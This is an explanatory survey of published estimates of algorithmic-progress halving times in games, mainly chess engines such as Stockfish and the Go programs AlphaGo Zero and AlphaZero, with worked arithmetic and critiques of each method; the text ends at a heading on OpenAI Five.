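# Halving times for the compute needed in games, vision and language: the published estimates compared

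## What a halving time measures and how it is estimated

Algorithmic progress is the part of progress in computing that comes from better methods rather than faster or more numerous machines. For example, a new chess program or image classifier may match its predecessor's performance with far fewer arithmetic operations. AI researchers usually express the pace of this progress as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute (the amount of computation) needed for a fixed level of performance to fall by half.

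Published halving times differ widely between fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a study from the AI company OpenAI, lists a halving time of 16 months for image classification on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It lists 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the team video game Dota 2. At face value, algorithms for Dota 2 improved almost twenty times as fast as algorithms for recognising photographs. However, Hernandez and Brown warned that the game figures cover shorter periods and depend more on the work of single research groups.

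To test whether the gap is real, we can check whether games still look faster when the estimates cover the same years, use the same method and count the same thing. The answer matters beyond games because forecasts of AI progress use these rates as inputs. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of efficiency progress disagree by an order of magnitude.

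### Definition and arithmetic

Algorithmic efficiency is performance per unit of compute. It does not depend on the hardware's speed or price. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as two times better than another if it achieves the same result on a benchmark (a standard test) with half the compute. The halving time of required compute therefore equals the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, and some authors prefer the second name.

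The definition holds performance fixed and lets compute vary. One can also fix compute and measure how much performance rises, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers both approaches. Performance gains are harder to interpret, because equal gains in a score can represent different amounts of progress, whereas halving compute means the same thing in image classification as in Go. Hernandez and Brown point out that improving a classifier's accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than improving it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, makes the same point about video games, where nobody knows whether twice the score means twice the skill.

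If the compute requirement falls by some factor (the gain) over a period *t*, the halving time *T* is

*T* = *t* / log₂(gain)

The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the efficiency gain. An eightfold gain is three halvings, so if it takes 12 months, the halving time is 12 / 3 = 4 months. Many authors instead report a yearly factor, which is 2^(12/*T*) for a halving time of *T* months.

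| Yearly fall in required compute | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 24 months |
| 1.7 times | 16 months |
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 8 times | 4 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months |
| about 25,000 times | 25 days |

The 25,000-fold yearly drop in the compute needed for Dota 2, in the last row, deserves some suspicion because it is an extrapolation. The 25-day halving time describes a gain over a couple of months, and converting it to a yearly factor assumes that the same pace would have continued for the other ten months.

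The usual comparison for halving times is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 11 over seven years. If a field's halving time is shorter than 24 months, its algorithms are improving faster than hardware did under Moore's law. Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. If a new machine performs twice as many operations per second and a new algorithm needs half as many operations, the job takes a quarter of the time.

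### What the studies count

Some studies count training compute, the arithmetic operations used to train a system once. Hernandez and Brown calculated it for image classifiers by multiplying the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them. They counted operations rather than dollars because, as OpenAI explains in its summary of the work, a dollar figure also reflects better hardware, fuller use of that hardware and changes in cloud infrastructure. Training compute covers only the final run and leaves out the failed attempts and the search for good settings, which can use more compute than the run itself. An algorithm that trains reliably on the first try may therefore save a laboratory a great deal of computation without affecting the measured halving time.

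Playing compute is the computation a game program uses to choose its moves. A chess program searches through possible continuations before each move. Around 2010, many Go programs played out large numbers of simulated games from the current position, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, treats the number of these "playouts" per move as a very good proxy for computation. A program that plays equally well with half the search has halved its playing compute, however much compute its training took.

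Outside games, the corresponding quantity is inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained system. It can move differently from training compute, even in the opposite direction, because a developer may train a system for longer so that it needs less computation in use. Hernandez and Brown focused on training because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about the cost of running them. Tadepalli's model of automated research depends on inference compute instead. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cautions against comparing a training-efficiency figure for a vision task directly with a fall in the cost of running language models, even though the same formula turns both into a rate.

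Researchers who study learning agents often count samples instead of compute. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and each frame or step of experience is one sample. Dorner defines sample efficiency as 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Sample efficiency matters for robots, which gather experience slowly and break. But it doesn't measure compute per step, and many techniques that save samples do so by using extra calculation to learn more from each one. Suppose a new agent needs a tenth of the frames but performs 20 times as much arithmetic on each. Its sample efficiency has risen tenfold, but its training compute has doubled. A halving time for samples therefore can't substitute for a halving time for compute, even though both are expressed as lengths of time.

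### Elo and hardware subtraction

Studies of chess and Go mostly report performance in Elo points, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. In its usual form, a player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 2,800 may represent different strengths on two lists with different opponents.

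Each doubling of a program's speed adds roughly the same number of points to its Elo rating, though fewer at high levels of play. Rating gains from better algorithms can therefore be converted into equivalent increases in compute. If better algorithms add as many points as one doubling of speed would have, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

Hardware subtraction relies on that exchange rate. Grace describes the method as subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. The remainder counts as software. Suppose the best programs gain 75 Elo points a year, hardware doubles in speed every two years, and each doubling is worth 50 points. Hardware then accounts for 25 points a year and software for the other 50. Those 50 points equal one doubling of efficiency, so the halving time is 12 months.

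However, the answer depends heavily on the assumed effect of hardware. If a doubling of speed is really worth 100 points, hardware explains 50 points a year and software only 25. Those 25 points are a quarter of a doubling, so the halving time becomes 48 months. An error of a factor of two in one input has made the result wrong by a factor of four. Grace calls the estimates of hardware's contribution in chess very noisy, so errors of this size are a practical concern.

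### Pairs and frontiers

A pair estimate needs only two systems, one older and one newer, that reach the same performance. The researcher divides the older system's compute by the newer one's to get the gain, then puts the gain into the formula. Newer systems usually end up performing better than older ones, so Hernandez and Brown counted only the part of the newer system's training that it needed to match the older one. If the old system used 100 units of compute, and the new one used 40 but matched it after 20, the gain is 100 divided by 20, or fivefold.

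This is simple and transparent, but the result depends entirely on two data points and their dates. When the dates are close together, the result can be absurd. In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of the language model GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that implies a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Epoch AI doubts that the pair reflects genuine software progress at all. Small uncertainties about dates also matter in less extreme cases. A fourfold gain gives a halving time of one month if the systems are two months apart, and a month and a half if they are three months apart.

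A frontier fit makes the estimate depend less on any one pair of systems. The researcher fixes a performance level, keeps only the systems that reached it with less compute than any earlier system, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against date. The slope of that line converts to a halving time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this procedure for language models, and Dorner uses a version of it for samples rather than compute.

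Frontier fits often have few points, and one mistaken measurement can remain the record for years. The estimate also depends on how the fit treats periods without improvement. Dorner's main method repeats the current record at the date of every new publication, so a year without improvement flattens the fitted line. A fit through only the record-breaking dates can miss that year and give a faster rate.

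The choice of target performance level affects both frontier fits and pair estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that early systems could have reached an easy target with modest extra compute, so later algorithms seem to have saved little. But early systems might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes the apparent saving enormous. Two fields can therefore show different halving times because researchers picked an easy target in one and a hard target in the other.

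### Statistical models

A statistical model estimate does not require any two systems to perform equally well. The researcher writes an equation that links performance to compute, data and date, fits it to many systems at once, and works out how much extra compute one year of algorithmic progress is worth. Ho and colleagues began with a known relationship for language models:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

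Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited *N* and *D*, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms by multiplying *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with publication date, so a later model behaves as if it had more parameters or more training text than it really did.

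The halving time for compute, *T*, depends on how quickly the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow. Suppose the first doubles in time *T*<sub>N</sub> and the second in time *T*<sub>D</sub>. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of data, so the two growth rates add and 1/*T* = 1/*T*<sub>N</sub> + 1/*T*<sub>D</sub>. For example, if the effective number of parameters doubled every 30 months and the effective amount of data every 15, the halving time would be 10 months. Erdil and Besiroglu used a similar model for image classifiers, with accuracy in place of prediction error and compute in place of the number of parameters.

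Using so many systems requires assumptions about how they relate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the assumption that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms. If laboratories with better algorithms also tend to use more data, the estimated rate of progress is too low, because some of the improvement from algorithms is attributed to data. The estimate is too high if good algorithms allow a laboratory to use less data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. The size of the error depends on how much the laboratories are assumed to differ, but its direction depends on which case applies, and nobody knows which one does.

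Whichever of these methods is used, a single halving time describes progress fully only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and many do not. Suppose one method needs 1,000 × *n* operations for a problem of size *n*, and another needs *n*². At size 100, the first method needs ten times as many operations as the second, but at size 10,000 it needs a tenth as many. This is a scale-dependent gain, an efficiency gain that grows with the amount of compute used.

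When an algorithm's gains depend on scale, they are hard to separate from the effect of a bigger compute budget. Existing estimates measure progress against time, but compute budgets grew exponentially over the same years, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that this growth drove much of the measured gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms improve performance only while compute keeps growing. A field whose budgets grew quickly could then show a shorter halving time than another field, even if its researchers found no more new ideas than the other's.

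## Chess

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the rules that chess programs (engines) used to judge positions by hand, so engines needed no training run. Estimates of algorithmic progress in chess therefore count the compute an engine uses to play.

### Grace's 2013 survey

Grace gathered evidence on chess as part of a wider survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know how quickly AI systems might progress once they could improve their own algorithms, and looked for clues in how people had improved existing ones. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, a runaway process of self-improvement might take about as long. Her six areas were logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems, game playing, the factoring of large numbers,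 physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She used competition results, rating lists, archived web pages, published papers and the recollections of programmers, and called the result a collection of "first glances".

Grace warned that a survey like hers will tend to overstate progress. People write about problems where algorithms have improved a lot, and some authors choose their examples to win support for a field. Developers also work towards whatever a benchmark measures, so skills that are easy to measure may improve faster than others. She trusted competitions more than retrospective accounts, and problems researchers singled out early more than those that became prominent after some progress. Chess does well by the second standard, since Alan Turing and Claude Shannon were writing about it around 1950.

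Overall, she found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much improvement as better hardware, though her figures outside games vary a good deal.

### The rating lists and the jump of 2008

Grace estimated that the best chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The ratings of the year-end leaders on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list rose fairly smoothly at that rate from 1985 to 2007. L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. Both figures include gains from hardware as well as software, because each year's leaders ran on the machines of their time. Grace found the evidence consistent with hardware accounting for about half the gain.

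The record is harder to interpret after 2006. On the SSDF list, all of the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. At that point a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the association moved some programs to a machine with a processor twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points.

Two other lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), also recorded large jumps around then, and neither changed its hardware. The SSDF jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, so Grace concluded that the new engine and the new machine had each produced a large gain. But these lists have problems too. The top CEGT ratings fell by about 200 points at the start of 2012, which can't reflect a real decline, because the previous year's programs still existed.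 One of the CCRL's organisers told Grace that experiments with its rating method probably explained its later jumps.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which follows the SSDF list from 1984 to 2018, treats the 2008 jump as equal to four years of progress at the usual rate, in an otherwise very regular series. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, dismissed the jump as an artefact of the SSDF list that similar lists lack, which contradicts Grace's reading of the CCRL and CEGT data. Whoever is right, only the slope over decades is steady enough to use. A halving time from a few years around 2008 would be worthless, because it would reflect extraordinary progress if the period included the jump and almost none if the period started just after it.

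### From shares to a halving time

The survey gives hardware's and software's shares of progress but no halving time. We can derive one if we assume that each doubling, whether of hardware speed or of algorithmic efficiency, adds the same number of points, *k*. Let *H* be the time in which hardware doubles in speed, and *T* the halving time for the compute that the software needs. Per unit of time,

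rating gain = *k* / *H* + *k* / *T*

The first term is hardware's contribution and the second is software's. If *r* is software's contribution divided by hardware's, then *r* = *H* / *T*, and so

*T* = *H* / *r*

The value of *k* cancels out. If software contributes as much as hardware, its halving time equals hardware's doubling time, and if it contributes half as much, its halving time is twice that.

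The remaining input is the doubling time of hardware, *H*. Hippke collected measurements of how many positions per second the program Stockfish 8 examines on home computers of different ages. It examined about 1,000 per second on a 386 processor from 1989 and about 71 million on a high-end AMD processor from 2021. That is 16 doublings in 32 years, or one every 24 months, the same pace as Moore's law. The measurements imply a doubling every 17 months in the 1990s and every 29 months after 1999. With *H* at 24 months, Grace's estimate for chess implies a halving time of about 24 months. The lower end of her range for all six areas would imply 48 months.

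As a check, half of 50 Elo points a year is 25 points a year from software. To convert that into a halving time, we need to know how many points a doubling of compute adds, for which the survey gives several estimates. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who created the chess machine Belle, found that each extra level of search added around 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that an extra level takes six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 77 points. The CCRL's ratings of the Rybka engine suggest 30 to 60 points for doubling the number of processors, and chess forums favoured 60 points for doubling processor speed.

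| Elo points per doubling | Halving time if software adds 25 points a year | Halving time if hardware doubles every 24 months and software adds the rest of the 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 months | 10 months |
| 50 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 60 | 29 months | 36 months |
| 77 | 37 months | 80 months |

The estimates in the middle column range from 14 to 37 months only because they use different values for the points gained per doubling. The last column also uses this value to subtract the full hardware contribution, so its spread is wider. The two methods agree only at 50 points per doubling.

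Neither of the extreme values, 77 and 30, is a good average for four decades. The figure of 77 comes from weak programs on slow machines, and Thompson already saw smaller gains per level above 2,000 points. The figure of 30 comes from strong modern programs and from extra processors, which help less than a faster processor does.

### How much a doubling of compute is worth

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses a larger data set, a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. (The lead author is the economist Neil Thompson, not the creator of Belle.) On average, the programs gained 37.6 Elo points and used 38% more compute each year. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling, and differences in compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

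If these numbers measure the effect of hardware alone, compute growth of 38% a year would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. That would leave about four points a year for algorithms, which would imply a halving time of roughly 19 years.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression compares different programs. A program from 2010 ran on a faster machine and used better algorithms than one from 1980, so the fitted effect of compute includes gains from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed to make use of it. They defend a causal reading by citing engineers' experiments and the large sums people have spent on faster machines. Those arguments show that compute improves play, but not that a doubling is worth 73 points to a program whose code stays the same.

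Measuring how compute affects a chess program's rating requires running the same program at different speeds. Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a free, open-source engine that has been among the strongest for over a decade. He started at 17.5 million positions per move, where the program's rating was 3,302, and repeatedly halved its compute. The first four halvings lowered the rating by 14, 20, 28 and 35 points. The last, from 8,500 positions per move to 4,300, lowered it by 335. The steps in between were uneven, partly because of chance in the games, but the losses tended to grow as compute fell. The twelve halvings lowered the rating by 1,399 points, or 117 each on average, although the loss per halving doesn't stay near that average for long anywhere on the curve.

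In chess, the rating gain from doubling compute varies, so the figures of 77 points for the 1970s and 30 points for the 2000s can both be right. The assumption behind the formula holds only over a limited range of compute. The gain also depends on the engine. In a similar test that Hippke cites, the gain for Houdini 3 dropped below 70 points per doubling only beyond 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

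### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

A pair estimate avoids the exchange rate. In July 2021 Hippke tried to give an old engine enough compute to match a new one, as described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). In his first attempt, he ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, against Stockfish on equal hardware, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Because Rebel never scored, its rating could not be measured, though it must be very low.

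He then chose engines closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. He varied their thinking times across sets of at least 100 games to find where the two were equally strong. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35 times. A factor of 32 is five halvings, which over eight years gives a halving time of about 19 months. The uncertainty in the factor changes this by less than a month.

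Hippke tested only blitz games, in which each side had 30 seconds or less for the whole game. He expected the result to hold for longer games but didn't test this. He turned off thinking on the opponent's time and used no opening books or tables of solved endgames, but estimated that these would have made little difference. Both engines came from the same project, though it was among the strongest throughout those years.

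The same post gives two Elo gaps between the versions. On the CCRL list, which includes many different engines, Stockfish 13 is 379 points above Stockfish 3. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, the gap is 631. Self-play inflates ratings, probably because successive versions share most of their code and so many of their weaknesses. A new version that corrects a fault can exploit it repeatedly against its predecessor, while an unrelated engine may never have had it. The developers also select changes by how well they score against the existing version, which favours such improvements.

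This strongly affects any estimate that starts from ratings. At 70 points per doubling, 379 points would be 5.4 halvings and 631 would be nine, so using the larger figure would shorten the halving time from 18 months to 11. The 32-fold result is less affected because it comes from finding the point of equal strength, which requires no conversion from Elo. It still relies on games between two versions of one program, so some of the bias may remain.

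Hippke also estimated how much of the progress came from hardware. A good home processor ran Stockfish about eight times as fast in 2021 as in 2013, and eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3 by 189 points. He concluded that compute explained 30 to 50% of progress, because 189 points is 30% of the 631-point gap and 50% of the 379-point gap. However, both gaps compare engines on equivalent hardware, so they already measure software alone. Counting doublings gives a cleaner split: hardware speed doubled three times in eight years and algorithmic efficiency five times, so software supplied five-eighths of the combined gain.

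### Are newer engines better only on bigger computers?

Hippke was responding to a question from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) that programmers design engines for the machines of their day. In a test at modern strength, the measured software progress therefore includes both improvements that would have helped at any time and adaptation to machines that earlier programmers didn't have. Someone who wants to predict what a surge of software research would achieve without faster computers needs a separate estimate of the first kind of progress.

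Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. The first match measures progress on the task the old programmers were working on, while the second also includes the effect of adapting software to modern hardware. If the new engine could win with 1% of the old machine's compute, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new machine's compute, software would have improved 100-fold on the old task, and much of the 10,000-fold figure would come from adaptation.

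He also wanted the new engine to use no more memory than the old machine had. He preferred to exclude endgame tables and anything learned from huge numbers of games if producing them took more compute than the older programmers could have obtained.

The experiments that followed suggest that the gain from software was large and depended on scale. For the first match, Hippke compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute. That is 5.6 halvings in 21 years, or a halving time of about 45 months. Hardware improved by far more than a factor of 1,000 in that time, so at the 1995 level of play, software contributed much less than hardware. The second match gave no finite figure in practice, because nobody could scale the old program up to modern strength.

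Hippke played 1,911 games between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, giving each about 17.5 million positions per move. Rebel drew 18 and won none, leaving it about 941 Elo points behind. Stockfish fell to Rebel's level only when he cut it to about 20,000 positions per move, 1/800 of Rebel's 16 million. The compute needed therefore halved 9.6 times in about 25 years, or once every 31 months.

We can also estimate the halving time by giving the old engine more compute. Rebel had a rating of 2,415 on a computer from 1994, and the modern machine, with nearly 200 times the compute, raised it by only 274 points, or 36 points per doubling. At that rate, Rebel would need 26 more doublings, or about 67 million times the compute, to make up the 941 points, and diminishing returns would raise the figure further. Over the same 25 years, 26 halvings give a halving time of under 12 months. The same pair of engines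 therefore gives a halving time of 31 months or less than 12, depending on which engine's compute we change.

The two directions are much closer for Stockfish 3 and 13. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 while searching about one-thirtieth as many positions per move, and Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as many to match Stockfish 13. Hippke played only ten games for the first figure. Still, it makes sense that eight years of development on broadly similar computers left less room for adaptation than 25 years did.

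The way engines search gives one reason why their gains grow with compute. The number of positions that an engine examines is roughly *b*^*d*, where *d* is the depth of the search in moves and *b* is the branching factor, the average number of continuations that it follows from each position. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a copy of Stockfish's technical documentation, newer versions have lower branching factors. Suppose better pruning reduces *b* from 1.8 to 1.7. At depth 20, the new engine examines about a third as many positions as the old one. At depth 40, it examines about a tenth. The same idea saves more on a faster machine because a faster machine searches deeper. (Equal depth doesn't guarantee equal strength, since an engine that ignores more moves will sometimes miss a good one.)

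A hardware overhang exists when computers are fast enough for a task but the algorithms are not yet good enough. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) found that Stockfish 8 would play at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in 1997, on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. When he measured the speed of old machines directly in the 2021 follow-up, instead of relying on a general speed index, the date moved to about 1997. Engines of the time did not reach that level on home computers until around 2006. The modern program's advantage shrank on the slowest machines, where there is too little computation for a clever search to save much.

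One reader of Christiano's post objected that chess is a poor guide to other fields. Its long record of steady progress may be a selection effect, because a problem that people have worked on for 60 years is one that no breakthrough has solved. Christiano agreed that progress on board games started early, but thought that chess was still informative alongside other fields. He saw machine learning, too, as a slow accumulation of small tricks. The objection does limit how far the chess estimate applies to other games, since a halving time of about two years may be typical of a game with a mature research community but not of one that researchers have just taken up.

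### Neural evaluation

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the neural network that the engine's developers added in August 2020 to judge positions. The older evaluation scored positions using chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned through test games. The new one, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), was trained on the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions, each after a search of moderate depth. A typical chess move changes only a small part of the network's input, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, used the technique first.

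The first network added about 90 Elo points in tests totalling 100,000 games against the old handwritten evaluation. The handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network by August 2023, when the developers removed it, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The 19-month halving time includes the change to neural evaluation, because Stockfish 13 has it and Stockfish 3 does not. At about 70 points per doubling, the first network accounts for a little over one of the five halvings. This figure is rough, because self-play may exaggerate the 90 points and the networks kept improving. Most of the gain since 2013 seems to have come from conventional programming.

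NNUE also makes Stockfish do more computation for each position, though the engine judges each position better. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined about half as many positions per second as the old one. A test that counts positions would therefore show about twice the efficiency gain from NNUE that a test of thinking time would. Hippke's 32-fold result is based on thinking time, so it includes the extra computation. His ten-game check in the opposite direction counted positions, so it probably overstates the saving.

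Neither kind of test includes the compute used to train the network, because both count only the computation done during play. This omission didn't matter for handwritten engines, but it is now substantial. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which they had rescored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a separate neural engine that itself took compute to train. Users can reasonably ignore this compute, because the training is done once and benefits everyone who runs the engine, but anyone comparing chess with Dota 2 or ImageNet has to account for it, because the halving times for those tasks count training compute. Some of the recent saving in playing compute comes from moving work from the game to the training run.

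Christiano wanted to use versions from before August 2020 for this reason. Another reader of his post added that the new versions need more memory than a 1997 computer had. Neural engines also seem less suited to slow machines. In Hippke's 2020 test, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on 1990s hardware.

### Recent versions

A newer estimate, based on two versions of Stockfish, comes from the team's announcement of version 17 in September 2024. The developers report that users who upgrade from version 14 can analyse games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality. Version 14 came out 38 months before version 17, and a six-fold speedup is 2.6 halvings, so the halving time is at most about 15 months, somewhat shorter than the 19 months for 2013 to 2021. Hippke's figure deserves more weight, because the announcement doesn't describe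 the test and the developers have an interest in a good result.

Independent ratings extend into 2026. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists ratings for Stockfish versions under short, long and very long time limits. The table shows the Elo gains between selected versions.

| Versions | Time between releases | Short | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 18 | 8.0 years | 470 | 338 | 268 |
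| 14 to 17 | 3.2 years | 113 | 61 | 75 |
| 17 to 18 | 1.4 years | 31 | 10 | 27 |

Over eight years, the Elo gain was much smaller with more thinking time. Better algorithms could still save more compute at larger scales, because each doubling of compute also adds fewer Elo points there. If version 17 needs a sixth of version 14's compute, the table implies 44 points per doubling at the short limit and 24 to 29 at the longer ones. Those values are close to what Hippke found for Stockfish 8 at high compute. Elo gains can therefore shrink from year to year while the halving time stays the same.

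The developers' tests still show larger gains than the independent index. The Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18, while the index shows 10 to 31. The team reported up to 44 more for version 19. Dividing the index's gains from version 17 to version 18 by the values per doubling above gives a halving time of 18 to 40 months, depending on the time limit. A difference of a few points would change these halving times by many months, so they can't show whether progress in chess has slowed since 2024.

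## Go and Dota 2

Grace found the evidence in Go, as in chess, consistent with hardware accounting for about half of progress. The best Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is Go's unit of handicap. The weaker player starts with roughly one extra stone on the board for each rank separating the players.

### One stone a year

The record for Go is patchier than the one for chess. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer tournament, played strong young human players with a handicap. The handicap that programs needed fell by a little under a stone a year, but unevenly, dropping from 17 stones to 13 in one year and staying the same over another three. From 2009 to 2013, a version of the program Zen gained close to one rank a year on KGS, an online Go server. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned Grace that data from before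 programs played on KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments. The KGS ratings have a different weakness, because programmers could use any hardware they liked and tended to bring better machines to important competitions.

Two experiments measured how much hardware contributes to playing strength by varying the number of playouts per move. One used the Go program Pachi, and the other used MoGo, a leading program of 2008, and the much weaker FatMan. Each doubling of playouts added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. The second experiment also showed that programs of the same date can differ widely in the search they need, since FatMan needed 1,024 playouts per move to be about as strong as MoGo with 64, or 16 times as many.

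By the same calculation as for chess, an even split between hardware and software implies a halving time of about 24 months.

Checking the halving time directly requires the value of a stone in Elo points, which Grace does not give. If a stone is worth 100 points, programs gained 100 points a year, as much as one doubling of compute provides. Hardware supplied half of that gain, so the halving time for software is 24 months. If a stone is worth 150 points, software supplied 100 points a year and its halving time is 12 months. The survey's figure for Go is therefore rough, and it refers to the compute used to play.

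### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

The largest advance in computer Go came after the survey, in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, the playout-based method that earlier programs used. Hernandez and Brown lacked the information to include this version in their estimates. They suggest that an Atari-playing agent from 2013, simply scaled up, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to reach AlphaGo's level. That is a thought experiment, so neither the survey's halving time nor theirs includes the 2016 advance.

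The Go estimate starts with AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017. It learned Go from the rules alone. Given a position, a neural network suggests promising moves and predicts the winner. A search uses those predictions to choose a better move than the network would alone. The program plays millions of games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results. Training therefore uses compute both to play the games and to adjust the network.

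AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training procedure. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current one, and AlphaZero dropped this test. AlphaZero also used 800 playouts per move in self-play instead of 1,600.

Hernandez and Brown took from earlier OpenAI work an estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so they counted only that part of the run:

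4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

Over about a year, that gives a halving time of 4 months.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations for AlphaGo Zero and 1.1 × 10²⁰ for AlphaZero, a ratio of 5.9. Using 5.9 instead of 4.4 raises the gain to 10.6 and shortens the halving time to 3.5 months, which is roughly consistent with the original estimate. But *Estimation*, which documents Epoch AI's methods, gives even its most confident figures a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction. If both figures are that good and their errors are independent, the 90% range for the halving time is about 2 to 10 months.

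Epoch AI's figures also seem to leave out self-play. A network of AlphaZero's size has about 24 million weights and applies them at each of the board's 361 points, so evaluating one position takes about 17 billion operations. Facebook's replication of AlphaZero played around 20 million games. At 150 moves a game and 800 playouts a move, this would need roughly 4 × 10²² operations, several hundred times the listed total. On another page, Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ operations, at least 150 times the figure for it in the table. That estimate may be higher because it includes self-play. Since the table probably covers only adjustments to the network, its ratio of 5.9 cannot be used to check the ratio of total training compute.

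Nobody outside DeepMind can properly calculate the total compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many machines played the system's training games, which probably took more compute than any other part of its training.

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, one for three days and a larger, stronger one for 40 days. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that AlphaZero beat the three-day version by 60 games to 40. Neither Hernandez and Brown nor Epoch AI's table states which version's compute they counted. If they counted the 40-day version's, the calculation divides the compute used to train the stronger system by the compute needed to match the weaker one. If both runs used the same number of machines, the three-day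 run used about a thirteenth as much compute, and substituting that figure would eliminate the eightfold gain.

The period is just as uncertain. The "year" ends with the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, published in December 2018, but an earlier version appeared in 2017, only 48 days after AlphaGo Zero's paper. An eightfold gain in 48 days would mean a halving time of 16 days, even shorter than the Dota 2 figure.

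### OpenAI Five and its rerun

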